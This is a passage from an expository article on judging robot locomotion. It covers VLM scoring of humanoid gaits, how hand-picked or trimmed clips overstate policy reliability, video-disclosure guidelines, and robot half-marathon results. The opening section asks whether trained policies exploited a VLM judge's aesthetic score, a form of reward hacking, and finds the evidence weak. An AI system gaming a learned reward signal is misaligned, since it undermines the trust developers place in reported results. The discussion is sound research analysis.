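A blended score of 6 adds 0.05 points to every step however the humanoid moves, or 0.05 × T over an episode of T steps. The policy can raise this total by staying up for longer, but not by moving in a way that the VLM would rate highly. A score of 4 subtracts 0.05 points from every step. The score therefore works like a small change to the bonus for staying upright, as Fu, He and colleagues themselves point out.

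Other results from the same work fit this reading. In the complete system, the team compared weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for the VLM's score, using 30 seeds each. Average joint acceleration was nearly the same, at 1,139.7 with the lower weight and 1,137.7 with the higher one. In an early trial, the VLM gave scores near zero to a humanoid that was still learning not to fall, and the policy ended up sitting down. A very low score makes each further step less valuable, so it could have weakened the incentive to stay up.

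The team also trained policies on a deliberately superficial reward, for an upright trunk and symmetrical arm swing, with no limit on jerky leg movement. Those policies had about five to six times the joint acceleration of the PhySA policy, but their average VLM scores were similar, at 4.81 to 5.02 compared with PhySA's 4.92. This counts against the idea that jerkier movement always gets a better score, although the comparison is not exact because the superficial policies had trained for only half as long.

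The 136 per cent rise is therefore poor evidence that the policies learned to exploit the VLM's judgement. A proper test would score each rollout and add that score only to that rollout's reward, which the team proposes as a next step. The results come from a workshop paper, and even in the main training run the humanoid stayed up for only about 1.9 seconds on average, so the ratings cover the first few steps of a walk rather than a settled gait. They support the narrower conclusion that a high aesthetic score from these VLMs does not guarantee smooth movement.

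### Comparing AI and human viewers

A direct test of whether a VLM can substitute for human viewers would show both the same clips and ask both the same question. Several 2026 papers come close to this. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), people rated 20 groups of three AI-generated videos of four-legged robots, with one video from each of three methods. Their average ratings ranked the methods in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The paper concludes that the VLM is a reliable substitute for people in this setting.

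Agreement on the order of three methods is a modest result, since two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. It also doesn't show whether the VLM and the viewers agreed about individual videos. The question on naturalness was whether the movement was "physically plausible and fluid", but movement can have one of these qualities without the other. Generated videos can also contain gross errors that a simulator never produces, such as a robot's body melting, and a VLM might recognise those but miss a slight limp.

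*RoboWorM* (2026) compared VLMs with human raters on generated videos of robots and found that the VLMs struggled to judge whether the movement obeyed physics and whether different camera views matched.

*ROOT* (2026), the closest match to learned gaits, describes a system that searches for a reward to produce a behaviour specified in words, such as a crab-like crawl for the simulated Ant or a canter for the four-legged Go2 robot. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches the rollouts during the search, but three other VLMs judge the final policies. Using different judges is a sensible precaution because the search may have favoured policies that Gemini overrates, but it does not protect against errors that the other models share.

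The three VLM judges receive views of each rollout from the left, the right and above, along with measurements from the simulator, and rate posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5. Human raters compare two videos and choose the one that better matches the description. Close agreement between the VLM and human judgments would not prove that the VLMs see movement as people do, because the VLMs also receive measurements. *ROOT* cautions that movement can look plausible even when its pattern of ground contacts is wrong, so it considers the VLM ratings alongside measurements from the simulator.

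The human result also leaves out ties. If a policy won 40 comparisons, lost 10 and tied 50 (invented figures), its reported preference would be 40 / (40 + 10), or 80 per cent, although raters saw no clear difference in half the comparisons.

*Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026), a paper on character animation, combines VLM comparisons, human ratings and measurements of jerk and foot sliding. It shows the VLM each pair of clips in both orders, in case the VLM favours whichever comes first. The same combination would suit learned gaits. If people and a VLM rated the same rollouts, and the simulator supplied the joint accelerations, researchers could find out whether human viewers share the VLMs' preference for jerky movement in PhySA's clips.

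## Which clips are published and which failures are left out

Viewers and AI models can judge only the clips they receive. A training program picks clips automatically, but a research team usually hand-picks a few to publish from a much larger set. The best three clips from a bad policy can look the same as three ordinary clips from a good one, even to a careful viewer, so viewers need to know how the team chose the clips.

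### Five points at which failures drop out

A developer makes choices at five stages between training a policy and publishing a clip. One is the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training.

| Stage | What the developer chooses | What viewers may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | One seed out of several | Seeds that led to hopping or walking backwards |
| Checkpoint | One saved copy of the policy | Earlier or later copies that did worse |
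| Rollout | One attempt from one starting state | Falls in the other attempts |
| Camera angle | One view of the body | A sideways lean, or a person holding a remote control |
| Cut | Where the clip starts and ends | A fall just after the end, or someone lifting the robot back up |

For example, if a developer trains with five seeds, saves 20 checkpoints per seed, and records 50 rollouts per checkpoint from three cameras, they have 15,000 videos to choose from. They can also choose where each clip starts and ends.

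Nakajima (2026) argues in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* that researchers who show only successful trials, or crop out a human operator, are rarely malicious and usually just want to show progress. But whatever the motive, a viewer who doesn't know what was left out will overrate the policy.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can also make it look better than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the developer tests each one ten times. There is a 68 per cent chance that at least one will score 8 out of 10 or better. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer has to test the chosen checkpoint again on new rollouts.

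### How a poor policy produces a good clip

If a policy succeeds in a share p of its rollouts, and each rollout is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A policy that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one successful clip in ten tries.

| Success rate | Chance of a clean clip in 10 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
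|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |

Attempts are quick and easy to run in a simulator. If each of the 4,096 robots in the Genesis World tutorial made one attempt with a policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, there would be a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real robot, at five minutes per attempt, 29 attempts would take almost two and a half hours. A single clean clip of a real robot is somewhat better evidence of competence than one from a simulator, because the team probably had fewer attempts to choose from.

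### What a run of successes can establish

Suppose that a team decides to film its next ten rollouts and publish them all, and none of them fails. The policy may still fail sometimes, since even an unreliable policy can get through ten rollouts by luck. The usual way to limit the failure rate, f, is to find the value at which n clean rollouts in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

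*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives this formula and the approximation 3/n, which works well when n is large.

| Clean rollouts, with none left out | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |

These limits don't apply when a team chooses its clips, because choosing makes clean clips more likely. If a policy fails nine times in ten, the chance that ten unselected rollouts all succeed is one in ten billion, so ten clean ones would be overwhelming evidence against such a high failure rate. But a team that makes 100 rollouts with this policy has a 55 per cent chance of getting at least ten good ones, and a team that keeps going until it has ten will get them eventually. In that case, whether the team publishes ten clips or sixty, they show only that the policy can succeed.

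Even when a team publishes every rollout, the limit applies only to the conditions in which the team ran them. *Physical AI* also warns that trials on a real robot may not be independent, because they share a setup or an operator.

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested robot arms with policies learned from human demonstrations. One policy had to fold a shirt from five starting arrangements, with five runs for each. It succeeded in all 15 runs from three of the arrangements, and the published totals imply that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 from the other two. A team that filmed only the three easy arrangements could publish every run and calculate that the failure rate was at most 18 per cent, although it was 28 per cent over all five.

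After the lab was reorganised, the same policy failed in all 8 new runs, even though the researchers had matched the starting arrangements to earlier ones. They suspect something else in the surroundings had changed. An accurate video from before the reorganisation would have been a poor guide to how the policy performed afterwards.

### Where the clip ends

Trimming a video can make a policy look competent even when nobody has selected the rollout. If a walking robot is equally likely to fall at every moment and stays up for ten seconds on average, it will last three seconds in 74 per cent of attempts (e^−0.3) but a full minute in only about one in 400 (e^−6). A developer could therefore cut a three-second clip without a fall from most of its rollouts.

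Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded how far each policy got in a longer task, in which two robot arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake, lift it and put it on a plate. This record lets readers compare a flatteringly edited video with the full result.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Picked the pancake up | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
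| Completed the whole task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

If the videos ended with the flip, policy C would appear to succeed in every rollout and do slightly better than policy B. But it completed the whole task only 17 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for policy B. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use the same figures to argue, also fairly, that the overall success rate understates how well policy C did, since it completed more than half the task every time. A clip of the flip is honest evidence that policy C can flip pancakes, as long as it isn't captioned as evidence that the policy can serve them.

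Where a clip is cut can also affect whether viewers agree that a run succeeded. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate while lowering the cup, and then tip it over on the table. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. If they had seen only the pouring, all three would probably have called it a success. To avoid such disputes, the researchers recommend that whoever designs the behaviour write detailed success criteria before the test, and that someone else judge the runs.

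### Advice on making robot videos

*Being Honest in Robot Videos*, a 2012 post on the robotics blog Hizook, asked researchers to add on-screen labels when a person was controlling the robot, the video was sped up, or the robot relied on external cameras or was attached to a cable. One example was a video of a robot folding towels, played at 50 times real speed. The robot took 20 to 25 minutes per towel, but the news site CNET reported that it could fold 25 towels a minute. The playback speed explains only part of that error, since even the sped-up video would have shown about two towels a minute. A commenter on the post recalled that Willow Garage, the company that made the robot, required the exact speed on every frame of its videos.

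Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris (2020), in *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos*, proposed a fuller set of rules. They ask researchers to

- mark edits, especially where shots from different trials follow one another
- record all trials, upload the footage if possible, and state how many attempts the successful one took
- show the playback speed whenever it differs from real time
- point out supporting systems, such as motion capture, scripted behaviour or a human operator.

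They take their bad examples only from their own work and that of their collaborators. In one video, a robot bakes cookies in a series of shots from many angles, and viewers cannot tell whether the shots come from one trial or how much footage is missing. Another shows a remotely controlled robot stacking cups in a single unbroken take, but the video leaves out how many attempts came before it. In a third, a robot follows spoken-style instructions about blocks, and nothing on screen shows that a motion-capture system is locating the blocks for it.

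Their good examples include a video of drones building a rope bridge. It starts at normal speed, speeds up to 20 times that and then returns to normal, so viewers can see how long the work really takes.

In their 2024 recommendations for evaluating policies, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of runs, the starting conditions and the success criteria, and to describe common or surprising failures with their frequency and with pictures or video. They also recommend that researchers comparing policies alternate between them without telling the judge which one is running. Descriptions of failures can reveal differences that a reel of successes would hide, even when success rates are nearly equal. In one of the team's tests, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. The first policy's failures were mostly failed grasps and drops, while the second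 picked up the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place.

The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (RAS), a professional body for roboticists, gives more weight to keeping an audience. In *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, on the society's website, Ackerman recommends one to three minutes and tells researchers that their objective is "not completeness". Ackerman, a journalist who has watched tens of thousands of robot videos, thinks a good one shows the most interesting parts of the research and leaves the rest to the paper. But he also likes to see about 15 seconds of failures at the end, and he wants any help the robot receives to appear on the video itself, not just in its description. The society's shorter *Video Submission Guidelines* cover length, file format, hosting and credits, but not the number of attempts, failures or playback speed.

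These two kinds of advice conflict less than they seem to. Sixty rollouts of 8 seconds each would take eight minutes to show, which is far too long for the video Ackerman has in mind, but a line of text giving the number of attempts adds no time.

### How much a label helps

A label only works if viewers take it in. Nakajima tested this in an experiment with 9,341 people in six countries. Each person watched 12 videos from a set of 20, some showing real robots and some computer-generated. Nakajima randomly assigned each person to see the videos alone or with a text that identified any computer-generated footage or remote control and explained the visible signs of it.

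Without the text, people were right 52.4 per cent of the time about whether someone was controlling the robot remotely. They were right about 64.7 per cent of the videos with remote control and 44.6 per cent of those without it. If everyone answered yes or no, they wrongly suspected remote control in about 55 per cent of the videos without it. Their sensitivity would then be about 0.2 on the measure used in the animation experiments, where 0 means guessing.

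The text disclosed any remote control, but it raised overall accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. Many people must have skipped, misunderstood or disbelieved it. Without the text, 43.5 per cent of answers overestimated the range of surroundings in which the robot could do its task, and the text reduced this by 1.6 points. When people then watched videos without labels, their estimates of what the robots could do were no longer detectably better.

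Nakajima concludes that robot videos should carry a permanent tag in one corner of the picture that identifies computer-generated footage and remote control. The results support labelling, but they also suggest that labels alone will correct the impressions of few viewers. All the real footage came from the Robotics & AI Institute, Nakajima's employer. This made it possible to check the answers, but it limits how far the results apply to other companies' videos. The experiment did not test a label giving the number of attempts, and the proposed tag does not include that number.

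### How often researchers follow the advice

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how often papers or project pages follow these rules for video. Rosen and colleagues describe playback-speed labels as common, but they give an impression rather than a count. An auditor could check for these labels by watching the videos. Checking whether a team had recorded all its trials would be much harder, because a project page with ten clips looks the same whether the team ran ten trials or a thousand.

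Researchers have studied a related question, how often papers report their trials in writing. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, examined 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers and found the number of trials behind a success rate in only 70, though the survey may have missed some. *PhAIL* (2026), a proposal for better robot tests, reviewed 13 papers on robots that follow written instructions. Those papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave a confidence interval.

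Both counts concern robots that handle objects, so they don't measure how well papers on walking robots report their trials. They do show that a reader who doubts a clip often won't find the missing numbers in the paper.

### Two races with a full list of starters

Public competitions provide a different kind of record because the organisers know how many robots started. Beijing held half-marathons for humanoid robots in April 2025 and April 2026.

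| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starters | 20 or 21 | 102 teams |
| Finishers | 6 | 47 |
| Share that finished | About 30% | 46% |
| Winning time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
| Human control | Operators guided most robots throughout | Close to 40% of teams ran autonomously |

The 2026 count of finishers comes from *北京機器人半馬賽 百餘隊競速*, a report on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*. For 2025, *百余台机器人同跑半马 “闪电”超越人类纪录* (2026), a Xinhua report republished by the Emirati news agency WAM, gives 20 teams, while *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) gives 21 robots. The description of human control in 2025 is from *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (闫, 2026).

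A clip of the 2026 winner would accurately show an autonomous robot on its way to beating the human world record of 57 minutes 20 seconds, but someone who saw only that clip would not know that 55 of the 102 teams did not finish.

Human control also affected the result. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 to encourage autonomy. According to ABC Color's *Robots humanoides rebajan casi dos horas tiempo del año pasado* (2026), a remote-controlled robot finished fastest, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, despite falling about 100 metres from the line. The adjustment raised its time to 57 minutes 59 seconds, so an autonomous robot from the same maker, Honor, won. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) describes an Honor robot that hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and finished after staff had adjusted it. ECNS identifies this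 robot as the winner, but the two articles may describe the same fall. Either way, a clip of the last 50 metres could leave out both the fall and the staff who helped.

Each team brought its own robot and controller and ran the course once, so the share of finishers doesn't measure the success rate of any one policy. A robot could also drop out for reasons unrelated to its gait. In 2025, for example, some robots lost a leg or fell apart. None of these reports counts the falls, and they don't divide the finishers by type of control, so readers can't tell whether autonomous robots finished as often as the others.

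Selecting clips can also make robots look worse than they are. Rosen and colleagues mention a popular compilation of robots falling over at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by an American defence research agency. An editor could make a similar film from the 55 teams that failed to finish in Beijing, and people who saw only that film would underestimate the field.

### The case for showing the best clip

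Many researchers show their best clip to prove that something is possible, which takes only one success. Rosen and colleagues quote the roboticist Nick Roy, who thinks the essence of robot research is to make a robot "do something that it could not do before" and to explain why. The first robot to land a backflip is news even if it fell on the previous 50 attempts. A rule that required 60 successful rollouts before publication would keep most early results from being published.

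This is a good defence of the modest claim that the body and the policy can produce the movement in those conditions, with whatever help the robot had. If motion capture located the blocks, the clip shows only that the robot can do the task with motion capture. A success in a simulator shows only that the simulated body can do it, which may mean little for a real one, as the half-cheetah that cartwheeled at 180 kilometres per hour shows.

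Chance can also produce a success. The Farama Foundation's randomly moving cart lasted 200 steps in one of its four rollouts, and a clip of that rollout would have looked like skill. A single success is stronger evidence of skill when random movement would almost never achieve it, as with a backflip that ends in an upright landing.

Ackerman's other defence is that anyone who wants the details can read the paper. The reply in Hizook's post is that most people outside universities never read papers, and that other websites embed the videos without their descriptions. A commenter on the post objected that a label such as "External Camera Localization" means something only to people who already know about the problem. Plainer wording, such as "the robot gets its position from cameras in the room", would meet that objection.

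### Choosing clips by rule and releasing the rest

A team can avoid most of the problem by setting a rule for choosing clips before it sees the results. For simulated walkers, the rule might be to publish the first ten rollouts of the final checkpoint, using seeds 0 to 9. Gymnasium's default recorder similarly picks episodes by number rather than by how they turn out.

The rule has to cover the training run and the checkpoint as well as the rollout. Otherwise the team could keep retraining until the first ten rollouts looked good. In a simulator, anyone who has the policy, the seeds and the same version of the software can repeat the rollouts and check that the team followed its rule. Rollouts on a real robot can't be repeated this way, but the team could register the number of attempts and the starting positions in advance, as Nakajima did with the survey's analysis plan.

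If there is room for only two or three clips, the team can make a fixed number of rollouts, rank them, and show the median and the worst. The median shows what usually happens, and the worst shows how the policy fails. But with only ten rollouts, the chance that any comes from the worst 5 per cent of what the policy does is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 60, it is 95 per cent.

The team also has to rank the rollouts by a measure relevant to its claim. Distance covered before the first fall would suit a claim about competence. Return is a poor measure of naturalness, because an upright walk and a walk with one leg dragging can earn the same return. For a claim about naturalness, the team would do better to draw clips at random or have independent viewers rank them.

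The most complete remedy is to release everything. Rosen and colleagues recommend uploading all recordings along with the short video. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also want researchers to publish the data from their evaluation runs, which they say is uncommon. For simulated bodies, saved simulator states are more useful than video because anyone can render them from another angle or see what happened after the published clip ends. The states for a 15-second humanoid rollout take up about 2 megabytes, so 60 rollouts would take up about 120 megabytes.

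Few people will watch 60 recordings one by one, but a team can play them all at once in a grid of small videos. A viewer can then see in eight seconds how many of the bodies fall, although the videos would be too small to show a tremor or a sliding foot. Reviewers who want a closer look can pick a few recordings at random from the archive.

A complete archive includes the attempts that the team abandoned or considered spoiled. If the team numbers every attempt as it starts, gaps in the archive are easy to spot. The published clip can then be labeled with its number and the overall result, for example "attempt 7 of 20; 13 succeeded".
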